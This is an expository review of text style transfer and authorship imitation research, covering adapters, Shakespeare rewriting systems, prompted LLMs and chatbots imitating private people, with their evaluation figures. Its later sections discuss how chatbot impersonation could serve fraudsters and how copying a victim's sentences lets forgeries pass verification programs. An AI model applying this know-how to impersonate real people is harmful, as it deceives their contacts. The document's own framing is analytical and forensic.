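An adapter, like StyleNet's S, is a removable set of weights attached to a shared network. StyleNet multiplies S into its weights, W = USV, so the network cannot run without some S in place, whereas an adapter is added to the weights, and removing it restores the original model. Rank-8 adapters on StyleNet's four input matrices would hold 4 × 8 × (512 + 300) = 25,984 weights, about a fortieth of what one style's S matrices hold. A wide S can turn W into almost any matrix, while an adapter's BA can change W in at most r independent directions. This limits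 how much an adapter can learn, but it can still learn an author's subjects along with the style.

The two methods have a similar structure, but this is not evidence that one was derived from the other. Hu and colleagues trace their method to earlier adapter layers and to research on low-rank matrices, and do not mention StyleNet.

Researchers now use these adapters for individual writers. *Small Is Enough* (2026) stores one adapter per user, which rewrites AI-edited text back into that person's style. *AuthorMix* (2026) trains an adapter for each of a few authors with plenty of text, then mixes the adapters layer by layer to approximate an author with only a few samples. Each AuthorMix adapter learns to restore an author's original text from a neutral paraphrase, much as SemStyle's language generator restored sentences from terms. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot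 Author-Style Transfer* (2026) covers scientists with about five abstracts each, too few to train an adapter for each person, so another network predicts the adapter's weights from three of the scientist's abstracts.

### EDITORS: removing content from an adapter's input

An adapter trained on Jack London's books may learn sled dogs and gold miners as well as sentences. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, try to prevent this in three steps:

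1. A chatbot rewrites every training passage as a list of plain facts, and the researchers train a temporary adapter on those facts.
2. They work out which directions in the model's internal numbers this content adapter responds to most. A *direction* here is a particular combination of those numbers.
3. They discard the content adapter and train a new one on the original passages, with those directions removed from its input.

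The program removes content by projection, replacing each input x with x − VVᵀx, where the columns of V are the k content directions. For example, if x = (3, 4) and the only content direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The original weights and the new adapter both receive this reduced input, but only in some parts of the model, so other parts can still process content. A single adapter serves all the authors, and the user names the author to imitate in the prompt. This is closer to SemStyle's marker than to StyleNet's interchangeable matrices.

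Wang and colleagues first tested the method on attribution, or naming the author of an unseen passage. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, accuracy was 82.3% for 30 literary authors, 80.4% for 50 journalists and 83.8% for 50 bloggers. An ordinary adapter reached 75.7%, 67.3% and 65.3%. The gains depend on a warm-up stage, in which the adapter first trains on complete inputs. Without it, accuracy fell to 73.3%, 66.8% and 62.1%, slightly below the ordinary adapter, so removing content directions alone does not seem to explain the improvement.

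In the imitation test, the researchers skipped the warm-up because it encouraged copying. They gave each system seven one-sentence summaries, such as "A group works together to survive after getting stranded", and asked it to write a passage from each summary in the style of each of the 30 literary authors. Six attribution programs then predicted the author, and two language models scored how well the passage followed the summary. BLEU here measures overlap with the imitated author's books, so a lower score is better.

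| System | Attributed to the target author | Follows the summary (0 to 100) | Overlap with the author's books (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 10.8% | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.3% | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1% | 68.2 | 27.4 |

EDITORS beat ordinary fine-tuning on all three measures. Increasing k, the number of content directions removed, from 4 to 16 raised the score for following the summary from 54.7 to 69.5 and changed style little. The comparison with prompting GPT-4 is less informative because that model dates from 2023.

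The style scores are probably too high, because four of the six attribution programs are themselves EDITORS models trained on the same authors. When the researchers used two independent style embeddings instead, EDITORS still came first, but with only 22.7% and 19.5%. Those embeddings are also weak judges, since they matched only 11.7% and 5.0% of genuine passages from the same collection to the right author.

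The evaluation used no human readers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that automatic judges may miss what an expert would notice. One story they showcase is a survival tale in the style of the American realist Hamlin Garland. All six attribution programs attributed it to Garland, and it got full marks for following the summary. Yet in a single sentence the narrator first has "no home to go to" and then is "a tramp who had a home".

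## Rewriting modern English as Shakespeare

EDITORS writes new passages from one-sentence summaries and can make up most of the content. Rewriting is more constrained because the source sentence determines the meaning of the new one. Shakespeare became a standard test for rewriting because study guides print his plays beside a line-by-line modern version. Few other authors have such parallel data, and most later methods are meant to work without it.

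### Learning from pairs

In *Shakespearizing Modern Language Using Copy-Enriched Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2017) used 16 plays and their paraphrases from the study site SparkNotes. They trained a network on 18,395 sentence pairs from 14 of the plays, tuned it on *Twelfth Night* and tested it on 1,462 sentences of *Romeo and Juliet*.

An LSTM reads the modern sentence forwards and backwards, and another writes the Shakespearean version, using attention to weigh the source words at each step. With so few pairs, the network has hardly met most names and rare words, so the researchers let it copy them from the source. For every word it writes, it mixes two sets of probabilities, as SentiCap did:

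P(word) = g × P₁(word) + (1 − g) × P₂(word)

P₁ is the word's probability according to the writing LSTM, which can produce any word in the vocabulary. P₂ is the word's probability of being copied from the source. It depends on how much attention the network gives the word there, and is zero for words not in the source. The network computes a new value of g, between 0 and 1, at each step.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the network has written "holy saint" and the next source word is "Francis". The LSTM gives "Francis" a probability of 0.001 and "flute" 0.3. If P₂ for "Francis" is 0.9 and g is 0.2, then "Francis" gets 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.72, and "flute" gets 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. In the real experiment, the network without copying turned "Holy Saint Francis, this is a drastic change!" into "it's the holy flute, what's the changed!" With copying, it wrote "holy saint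 francis, what a change is here!", which is Shakespeare's line.

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Source sentence, unchanged | 21.1 |
| Word-by-word replacement from a dictionary | 17.0 |
| Statistical phrase translation | 24.4 |
| Best network without copying | 11.4 |
| Best network with copying | 31.1 |

The network needed a dictionary as well as copying to outperform statistical translation. The dictionary paired 1,524 Shakespearean words with modern ones. Before training, the researchers moved the word vectors of each pair closer together, and the best network kept those vectors fixed during training. No version without the dictionary scored above 23.8.

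The unchanged modern text already scores two thirds as high as the best network's output, and the researchers did not ask human readers to judge the results. In one printed example, the network turned "I am in a rush" into "i stand on sudden haste", which matches the line in *Romeo and Juliet* word for word. The play was supposedly not in the training data, so some of the test text may have leaked into it.

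### Cross-alignment

Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, trained a network on two separate collections of sentences, one in each style:

1. An encoder reads a sentence with its style label and turns it into a list of numbers, which should represent only the content.
2. A generator turns these numbers and a style label back into a sentence. Given the original label, it learns to reproduce the original sentence.
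3. Given the other label, it produces a rewritten sentence. There is no correct answer to compare this with, so the training is adversarial, like ATTEND-GAN's. For each style, a network called a discriminator learns to tell rewritten sentences from real ones.
4. The encoder and generator learn to reproduce the originals and to fool both discriminators.

The loss for the encoder and generator is the reconstruction loss minus the two discriminators' losses, so it falls when the discriminators make more mistakes. The discriminators take the generator's internal numbers as input instead of its words, because the training signal cannot pass through the discrete choice of a word.

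A discriminator checks only whether the rewritten sentences look right as a group, so the method depends on both collections having the same mix of content, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. It works surprisingly well when they do. In one experiment, the researchers replaced every word in 200,000 review sentences with a code word, then trained the network on these and on 200,000 different, unencoded sentences. It decoded new sentences with a BLEU of 57.4, compared with 7.2 for a simpler version that aligned only the content numbers. A translation system trained on matching pairs reached 97.2.

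Their main test was to reverse the sentiment of Yelp restaurant reviews. Human judges found that 41.5% of the rewritten sentences kept the original meaning, except for the sentiment. "My appetizer was also very good and unique" became "my appetizer was also very cold and not fresh whatsoever", but "i love the ladies here!" became "i hate the doctor here!"

### Delete, Retrieve, Generate

Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, noticed that the sentiment of a sentence often depends on a few phrases, so a program can change the sentiment by replacing only those. Their example is making "The chicken was delicious" negative.

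**Delete.** The program looks for phrases of up to four words that are much more common in positive reviews than in negative ones. It computes

salience = (count in positive reviews + 1) / (count in negative reviews + 1)

and treats a phrase as a marker of positive sentiment if the result exceeds a threshold, which was 15 for Yelp. If "delicious" occurred 2,999 times in positive reviews and 59 times in negative ones, its salience would be 3,000 / 60 = 50. If "chicken" occurred 1,199 and 999 times, its salience would be 1.2. The program deletes "delicious" and keeps "The chicken was".

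The retrieve step then searches the negative reviews for a sentence with similar remaining words, such as "the chicken was bland", and takes the negative marker from it. This makes it more likely to find "bland" than "rude", which is just as negative but doesn't describe chicken.

In the generate step, a recurrent network takes "The chicken was" and "bland" and writes a complete sentence from them. The researchers trained it to rebuild ordinary reviews from their own content words and markers. They randomly swapped about a tenth of the markers for similar ones so that the network wouldn't just stitch the pieces together.

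Judges rated each output from 1 to 5 for grammar, content and sentiment, and counted it as a success if it scored at least 4 on all three. The system succeeded on 29% of the Yelp sentences, compared with 14% for cross-alignment and 75% for human rewriters. Li and colleagues also tested it on StyleNet's caption collection, where it succeeded in making 43% of the captions romantic or humorous. In one caption, it wrote that a dog was in shallow water "to search for bones", much like the dog "in search of the missing bones" in StyleNet's own output.

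### Why sentiment was the easier task

Cross-alignment requires two collections of text that cover the same subjects, as positive and negative restaurant reviews do, but the works of two authors rarely meet this requirement. If one collection is Shakespeare and the other is tweets, a discriminator can recognise Shakespeare by words such as "duke" and "dagger", and the generator can fool it by adding those words. Deleting phrases can miss Shakespeare's style because it is partly in his grammar and word order, as in "I know not", where every word is also ordinary modern English. Li and colleagues concede that phrases cannot always separate content from the attribute a system is meant to change.

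*Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) tested a later version of the deletion method on Shakespeare. This version, from *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer* (2019), replaces the recurrent network with a more modern type of network. It copied its input almost word for word, and a classifier found the target style in only 53.1% of its output.

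Sentiment is also a poor stand-in for style, because changing a sentence's sentiment changes its meaning. For example, a system might turn "The chicken was delicious" into "The chicken was bland", which contradicts the original. Krishna and colleagues call this *attribute transfer* and left sentiment out of their tests. They argue that true style transfer must produce a paraphrase of its input. Even when the task was to make text more or less formal, which should not change the meaning, judges accepted fewer than a quarter of the outputs of two leading systems as paraphrases.

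### Paraphrasing and then reversing the paraphrase

Krishna and colleagues' own method, STRAP, makes the missing pairs by machine. To learn Shakespeare's style, it needs only his original lines:

1. A paraphrasing model rewrites each line in plain English.
2. A second model, the *inverse paraphraser*, learns to recover Shakespeare's line from the plain version.
3. To rewrite a new sentence, the user puts it through the paraphraser and then through the inverse paraphraser.

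To rewrite a new sentence *s*, the system paraphrases it and then runs the inverse paraphraser on the result, which gives inverse(paraphrase(*s*)). Each style has its own inverse paraphraser, and users change style by swapping it. Both models are versions of GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019, and both are trained with the standard cross-entropy loss. The inverse model for Shakespeare trains on machine-made paraphrases as input and real Shakespeare as the target output. It therefore doesn't learn to write clumsy Shakespeare from clumsy paraphrases, though it can learn from them to add or change content.

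The paraphraser has to change sentences a lot, because the inverse model doesn't need to learn to add any style that the paraphrase keeps. To train the paraphraser, Krishna and colleagues started with 51 million pairs of English sentences made by machine translation from Czech, and kept only about 75,000 pairs in which the two sentences meant the same but shared few words and put them in a different order. They then tested it with a classifier trained to recognise eleven styles, including Shakespeare, James Joyce, the Bible and tweets. The classifier identified the right style for 88.9% of the original sentences and 42.5% of their paraphrases. Guessing would be right 9% of the time, so the paraphrases still keep a good deal of style.

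New sentences go through the paraphraser too, even if they are already in plain English, because the inverse model was trained only on that paraphraser's output. When the researchers skipped this step, style accuracy on Shakespeare fell from 71.7% to 40.1%. SemStyle and AuthorMix use similar reversals, while some models trained on a novelist's works turn plot descriptions back into the novelist's prose.

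The researchers compared STRAP with two systems that had also learned without paired sentences. One adapts a machine translation method that needs no parallel text, and the other treats each sentence's unseen counterpart as a hidden variable to infer. In the table, one classifier measures style, another measures fluency, and a third program compares the output's meaning with that of a human reference. The joint score combines all three.

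| System | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, unchanged | 9.6 | 67.1 | 79.1 | 7.2 |
| Unsupervised translation (2019) | 70.5 | 37.5 | 49.6 | 14.6 |
| Hidden-variable model (2020) | 71.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 16.3 |
| STRAP | 71.7 | 56.4 | 85.2 | 34.7 |
| Human reference | 90.4 | 100 | 79.1 | 70.5 |

STRAP scores about the same as the older systems on style and much higher on meaning and fluency. The gap was wider when human judges rated 150 outputs from each system. They accepted 79.3% of STRAP's sentences as paraphrases, compared with 37.3% for the hidden-variable model. Only 47.3% of STRAP's sentences were grammatical paraphrases that also passed the style classifier, compared with 9.3% for the hidden-variable model.

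Much of STRAP's lead comes from GPT-2, which had already learned English from a huge collection of text. The paraphrasing method needed a strong language model to work. When the researchers replaced GPT-2 with LSTMs trained from scratch, STRAP's joint score fell to 13.6, below both older systems.

STRAP scores higher on fluency than the human references. The references include Shakespeare's own lines, and the fluency classifier accepts only about 60% of those as good English. The unchanged sources and the references have the same fluency, which suggests that the Shakespeare scores combine two tasks, rewriting into his style and out of it. Rewriting other styles as Shakespeare is harder. In a separate test with sentences in the ten other styles, STRAP's best joint score was 16.6, though there the classifier had to choose among eleven styles instead of two.

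At its best, STRAP restructures the sentence as well as replacing words. It turned the tweet "yall kissing before marriage?" into "And you kiss'd before your nuptial?" Its errors often begin in the paraphrase. The paraphrase changed "Have you importuned him by any means?" to "did you ever try to import him?", which became "hast thou ever tried to import him?" in the biblical version. In another case, the paraphrase correctly kept a speaker's mention of classes at a place called Ray Hubbard, but the inverse paraphraser replaced the place with "the house of the Dukedom" in the Shakespearean version.

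### How to cheat the tests

Krishna and colleagues also surveyed 23 earlier papers on style transfer. They built a program to show that a useless system can get a good average score in practice too. For Shakespeare, the program copies half of its inputs unchanged and outputs random sentences in the target style for the other half.

Suppose a system is given two modern sentences, copies the first unchanged, and replaces the second with a random line of Shakespeare. The copy scores 0 for style, 1 for meaning and 1 for fluency, while the random line scores 1, 0 and 1. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and their geometric mean is 0.63, which looks respectable even though neither output is a usable rewrite.

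On the formality task, this program had a geometric mean of 58.9, ahead of the unsupervised translation system (58.7) and the hidden-variable model (58.5). On Shakespeare it scored 51.6 and beat the first of them (50.8) but not the second (53.5). Krishna and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the three scores for each sentence before averaging:

J = average over all sentences of style × similarity × fluency

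Style and fluency are each scored 0 or 1 for a sentence, so failing either makes the product zero. In the example above, J is 0 for both sentences. The cheating program's actual score on Shakespeare fell to 4.1. Only three of the 23 papers had combined their scores sentence by sentence, so many of the published rankings may have favored systems that did well on different measures in different sentences.

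### Asking a language model

STRAP needs thousands of sentences in the target style and a separate model for each style. *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models* (Reif, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs neither. The prompt to a large language model contained several sentences with rewrites of various kinds, then a new sentence and an instruction such as "more melodramatic". The model learned the format of the task from the examples and applied it to styles not among them. The examples helped because models of the time often responded to an instruction alone by commenting on the text. Google's LaMDA failed to give a valid rewrite 25.4% of the time without the examples and 0.6% of the time with them.

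Judges rated the rewrites almost as highly as ones the researchers had written. But the researchers had told the judges not to mark down changes of meaning that the instruction made necessary, which is a lenient standard for a model that embellishes. In one example, the source sentence describes an old man in "a weatherbeaten brown coat". The melodramatic version leaves out the coat and describes "a grizzled old man, the light of life faded from his sunken eyes".

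On the Yelp task, a classifier found the intended sentiment in 90.6% of LaMDA's rewrites, compared with 86.2% for Delete, Retrieve, Generate and 73.4% for cross-alignment, both older methods. But LaMDA had the lowest BLEU score, 10.4 compared with 31.1 and 17.6 respectively, which Reif and colleagues attributed to its tendency to add information. When they asked the model only for a paraphrase, judges still rated the result highly for being "more formal" and "more melodramatic", an early form of the default style of today's chatbots.

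Prompting let users request any style by describing it in words. Thirty members of a creative writing group tried an editor built on the method and made 333 requests, including "to be less diabolical" and "to be more Dickensian". The formal tests did not cover named authors, so they did not measure whether the results sounded like Dickens.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Prompting is now the usual way to change a text's style, but trained systems still do better in direct comparisons. Liu and Koehn (2026), in *RT-SFT*, applied a new version of STRAP's idea to Shakespeare. They translated his lines into Chinese or German and back into English, which weakens the style because translation systems tend to produce generic phrasing. They then trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to recover the original lines from these translations.

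With five examples in the prompt, Llama without further training passed a style classifier 77.1% of the time and had a BLEU of 12.8. The unchanged modern text had a BLEU of 15.4, so its wording was closer to Shakespeare's than the prompted model's output was. The best trained version passed 84.2% of the time and had a BLEU of 17.4, but it also used a list of names and terms to substitute. Without the list, its BLEU was 14.8. Leaving out the round trip for new sentences lowered the trained model's style accuracy to 73.1%, just as leaving out the paraphraser had lowered STRAP's.

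These numbers have two limitations. The classifier labeled less than 1% of the modern sentences as Shakespeare, so the two styles were easy to tell apart, and a few archaic words may be enough for a sentence to be classified as Shakespeare. Llama 3.1 8B is also far weaker than the chatbots most people use.

Stronger models have done only moderately well at imitating other literary authors. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) used GPT models to rewrite texts in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, then tested whether a classifier trained on the real authors could identify the author being imitated. The classifier was right about 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the author, compared with 33% for random guessing. It relied on sequences of three to five letters, which reflect subject matter as well as style.

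Matching the style of a sample text is harder than writing in a named style. Yang and Carpuat (2025) call it an open challenge in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*. They got better results from prompting by basing the prompt on an analysis of the sample's *register*, the kind of language it uses for its situation and purpose.

Measuring the results of style transfer also remains a problem. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written Russian, reviews research showing that measures of content are still affected by changes in style. It also cites a survey of 97 style transfer studies that found no standard method for human evaluation.

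The most useful recent comparison is *HyperStyler* (2026), which used human judges to compare OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with HyperStyler, a system trained for the task. Judges saw a source text and its rewritten version and chose the one closer to the target author's style. They chose GPT-5.4's version 47% of the time and HyperStyler's 61%. The two systems preserved meaning almost equally well, with scores of 1.17 and 1.15. Judges should choose a rewrite about half the time if it makes no difference to the style, so GPT-5.4 had not brought the texts detectably closer to their targets. The task was harder than imitating Shakespeare because the target authors had left only small samples of writing and a model could not rely on words like "thou" and "hath".

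## Chatbots asked to write like a particular ordinary person

A private person is harder for a chatbot to imitate than a famous author. A chatbot's training data probably includes everything Dickens published, along with many parodies of him, so a user can ask for his style without supplying an example. It contains little or nothing by a typical online shopper, and nothing that links a stray comment to the person who wrote it. The chatbot has to learn the shopper's style from samples in the prompt, and someone posing as the shopper may have only a few reviews or emails to provide.

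### Authorship verification as the test

Few readers know how a particular shopper writes, so researchers usually test these imitations with authorship verification. An imitation succeeds if the program accepts it as the work of the person who wrote the samples. In their study of Amazon reviewers, Gupta and Ishihara computed a style embedding for each text and measured the cosine distance between embeddings:

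distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists of numbers, a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. Reviews by the same person were 0.1967 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.3713 apart. A threshold of 0.2648 best separated the two groups, so the researchers counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the samples was below that threshold.

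Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and a reviewer's samples came out as (4, 3) and a chatbot's imitation as (0, 5). Then a · b is 4 × 0 + 3 × 5 = 15, both vectors have length 5, and the distance is 1 − 15/25 = 0.40. That is above the threshold of 0.2648, so the imitation fails. A new review by the same reviewer at (7, 24) would have a distance of 1 − 100/125 = 0.20 and would pass.

### Six chatbots and 100 reviewers

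Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 reviewers whose style varied least from one review to the next. They took six reviews by each person and split them into two groups of three. A model received one group, about 2,100 words, and had to write a new review of 600 to 900 words about a kind of product that the samples did not cover. In a simple prompt, they asked the model to learn the style and write the review. In a complex prompt, they also listed what to match, including sentence rhythm, vocabulary and tone, and forbade copying sentences or phrases. With two groups and two prompts for each person, each model wrote 400 reviews.

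| Model | Average distance, simple prompt | Average distance, complex prompt | Accepted, simple prompt | Accepted, complex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 | 0.30 | 29% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 | 0.53 | 3% | 0% |

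On average, the reviews from every model except Gemini were further from the samples than a stranger's review would be, though Claude's were only slightly further. The detailed instructions made little difference, except that Grok did worse with them.

The models would probably have done worse with more typical reviewers. These 100 people had the most consistent reviews of 2,144, and every model except DeepSeek imitated people more closely when their reviews were more consistent. Whether a person's style was unusual made no reliable difference. The researchers had also kept only people whose genuine reviews all fell within the threshold of one another, so the real reviewers would have scored 100% on the test that Gemini passed about a third of the time. They ran the experiment in December 2025 and January 2026, and newer models may do better. In the earlier *Unveiling Identity Deception in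 Cybercrime*, Thompson and Ishihara (2025) found that ChatGPT also failed to imitate 50 Amazon reviewers, because it reverted to its own exaggerated vocabulary.

### Copying mistaken for imitation

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Gupta and Ishihara searched each generated review for sentences from its samples. In Gemini's reviews they found 743 exact matches with the simple prompt and 690 with the complex one, which forbade copying. No other model had more than 47. People repeat themselves too, so they also compared each person's two groups of genuine reviews and found 58 exact matches.

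To catch looser copying, the researchers computed the Jaccard score of pairs of sentences, which is the number of three-word sequences the two share divided by the number that occur in either. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and the generated review had "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The first sentence has seven three-word sequences and the second has eight. They share five, so the score is 5 / (7 + 8 − 5) = 0.5. The highest scores for each person averaged 0.33 between a person's own reviews and over 0.9 between Gemini's reviews and the samples.

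A verification program cannot distinguish copying from imitation. If a chatbot returned one of the samples unchanged, the distance to that sample would be zero, a perfect score, even though the text would not show that the chatbot could imitate the person's style. Copying also stops working when the new text has to discuss something the samples never mention. Gupta and Ishihara therefore regard Claude's 2.5% as better evidence of real imitation than Gemini's 32.5%.

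Imitations should still be allowed some repetition, because favourite phrases are part of a person's style. One reviewer's samples include "happy with this purchase I would buy this again", and that person may well write it again. The models other than Gemini mostly reused fewer phrases than the reviewers did, which may be one reason their reviews didn't pass. Overlap should therefore be judged against how much the reviewers repeat themselves, since an imitation can reuse too few phrases as well as too many.

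### Emails, news, forums and blogs

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well older models imitate the news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blogs of 400 people. Each prompt contained five samples of one person's writing and a neutral summary of a real text by that person. The model wrote a text from the summary, and two verification programs compared it with the real one. As a control, the researchers also gave four of the models the summary alone. The table shows the average results for those four.

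| Kind of text | Accepted, with five samples | Accepted, with no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 96% | 94% |
| Emails | 96% | 85% |
| Reddit posts | 61% | 53% |
| Blogs | 19% | 9% |

The first column shows high acceptance rates for imitations of journalists and office workers, but the second shows that the programs accepted almost as many texts from models that had never seen the person's writing. The imitation and the real text had the same subject, and the programs were evidently reacting to the subject as well as the style. Giving the models samples of the person's writing raised the acceptance rate by 2 percentage points for news, 11 for emails, 8 for Reddit and 10 for blogs. These gains are a better measure of imitation than the totals.

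Wang and colleagues found that raising the number of samples from two to ten made little difference, so a shortage of text is not the only obstacle. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made the results worse, cutting acceptance for emails from 95% to 81%.

### Imitations against forensic methods

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, reached a much less favourable result for emails, although they also used the released correspondence of the energy company Enron. They gave GPT-4o samples of a target's writing and asked it to rewrite a text by somebody else. This text was the same for every target, so subject matter could no longer help the imitation. Three of their six verification methods also replaced nouns, verbs and other content words with grammatical labels before comparing texts.

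The researchers reported their results as likelihood ratios, the form that forensic scientists prefer for evidence in court:

ratio = P(score if the same person wrote both texts) / P(score if different people did)

If a score is ten times as common among texts by different people as among texts by the same person, the ratio is 0.1 and its base-10 logarithm is −1. A negative logarithm is evidence that the named author didn't write the text, a positive one is evidence that they did, and one near zero is inconclusive.

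Most of the logarithms were negative for emails, text messages and tweets. Imitation tweets were the easiest to reject and imitation emails the hardest. One method, AdHominem, often gave values near zero, which were inconclusive. None of the four kinds of prompt was consistently better than the others. They ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which GPT-4o drew up three plans, voted on them, wrote five drafts and voted again.

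Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. On emails, one method's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for the imitations. Zeng and Nini trace this at least partly to vocabulary, since GPT-4o used a wider range of words than the people it imitated and repeated itself less. Repetition is part of a person's style, and a chatbot loses it by varying its wording. Gupta and Ishihara similarly found low reuse of phrases in most of the models they tested.

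Gupta and Ishihara review earlier studies showing that more deliberate methods can sometimes fool verification programs, just as fine-tuning can produce convincing imitations of novelists.

### The models' own habits

A prompted imitation usually stays closer to the model's default style than to the target. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) measured the stylistic distance between sets of five texts, using posts by 50 bloggers and imitations by Qwen 3, an open model. Two sets of posts by the same blogger were 0.24 apart, and sets by different bloggers were 0.37 apart. Qwen's texts were 0.52 from the target without any information about the blogger and 0.49 with five sample posts. Its imitations of two different bloggers were only 0.14 apart, closer than two sets of posts by the same blogger. The samples did have some effect, because a program could usually tell which imitations had the same target.

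These habits also differ from one model to another. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier on counts of words and word pairs. For 87% of reviews, it correctly identified which of the six models had written the review, or that a person had. The word "compared" was the most useful clue that Grok had written a review, and "great" was the second most useful clue that a person had. Several contractions, such as "don't", appear twice in the list of useful words, probably because the program counted spellings with straight and curly apostrophes as different words. Part of the classifier's accuracy may therefore come from typography, which is easy to change.

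When a model does pick up a writer's habit, it tends to overdo it. Sawant had another language model look for five traits of each blogger's style. It found 54% of them in texts that Qwen had written from a description of the style, but only 43% in the blogger's own posts. The exaggerated imitations scored higher partly because the description and the list of traits both came from a language model's reading of the same blogger.

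In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used an archive of 434,085 messages to build a system that imitated one of the researchers in live chats. His friends noticed that it exaggerated his style. They complained of too many emojis, of "Yo bruh" three times in the same format, and of a "let's gooooo" that came too early in the conversation. One friend expected him to push back at an insult, but the system never did.

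### What this means for fraud

A fraudster has to convince a person, who may be much easier to fool than a verification program. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues found in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* that measurements of style could separate Japanese texts by seven models from human ones, but readers had difficulty telling them apart.

Whether an imitation is convincing depends a great deal on how well the reader knows the supposed sender. In *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), judges ranked a volunteer's real answers to questions alongside answers from several imitations, which were based on ten years of the volunteer's private messages. Seven acquaintances picked the real answers most often, while five strangers, given only a short profile, preferred some of the imitations. The study had only one target and twelve judges,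 but it suggests that an impostor would fool a new customer or a distant colleague more easily than a close relative.

Even acquaintances are unreliable at telling whether a person or a chatbot imitating them is writing. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), participants chatted for three minutes with either somebody they knew or a model posing as that person. They mistook the best prompted model for the real person in 25% of its chats, and accepted the real person as genuine in only 71% of theirs. When Wellyanto and colleagues had people imitate one another in groups of three friends, the third friend identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, little better than chance. Their system did reasonably well by this low standard. Friends chose it over a human impostor in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the man it was imitating over it in 13 of 20, though neither result is distinguishable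 from chance.

The participants in these experiments knew they were looking for an impostor, but someone who gets an urgent request from a relative's account usually isn't looking for one. A cruder imitation may therefore be enough, and a familiar style is weak evidence that a message is genuine. Writing samples are also getting easier to collect. Wellyanto and colleagues report that OpenAI released a plugin in August 2026 that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. A user's message archive contains the writing of everyone they have corresponded with. The archive the researchers used for their own system involved 2,949 other people, none of whom had explicitly agreed to its use.

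### What this means for forensic evidence

Chatbots prompted to write like a particular person tend to reproduce a conspicuous habit without the pattern behind it. A murderer made a similar mistake long before chatbots, in a case that Zeng and Nini recount. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie on a trip round the world and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. The emails deceived some of the people who knew her, but forensic linguists saw that his semicolons had a different grammatical function from hers.

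The experiments suggest that verification still works against a forger who simply prompts a chatbot. But a program's acceptance of a message is less conclusive than it used to be, because a forgery can pass by reusing the victim's sentences. If examiners have the texts the forger used, they can check for this by searching the disputed message for phrases from them.

A verification program could also reject a genuine text because its author started from a chatbot's draft. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit machine-written drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until they sounded like their own writing. The edits moved the drafts towards each person's style, but the results remained closer to the model's style than to the person's unaided writing. The participants nevertheless rated the edited texts as equally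 representative of themselves.

The likelihood ratio compares the named author with other people, but examiners now also have to consider whether a chatbot imitated that author or the author used a chatbot. If a method has been tested only on text that people wrote without a chatbot's help, its error rate in these two cases is unknown. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) argues that chatbots make older calls for rigorous validation of authorship analysis more urgent.

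## Models trained on one novelist's complete works

A chatbot prompted with a few pages of somebody's writing mostly keeps its own style. Novelists publish enough text to fine-tune a model and change that style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations of famous authors by prompted chatbots, fine-tuned chatbots and creative writers from American master's programmes. Readers with the same training as the writers preferred the human imitations to those of prompted chatbots, but they preferred the imitations of a chatbot fine-tuned on the author's complete works to the human ones. A 2026 revision of the paper enlarged the group of general readers, who favoured the fine-tuned chatbot even more strongly.

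### The writing contest

Five doctoral students in English literature helped the researchers choose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie, Margaret Atwood and Ernest Hemingway, and a passage by each. Without seeing the passage, the contestants had to write up to 450 words with the same content in the author's voice. They worked from a detailed description of the content, 20 other samples of the author's work and notes on the author's style.

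The 28 human writers chose which authors to imitate, had no deadline and earned $75 per passage. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, each wrote one passage per author from the same prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 versions of GPT-4o, one for each of 30 living authors, and generated one passage with each.

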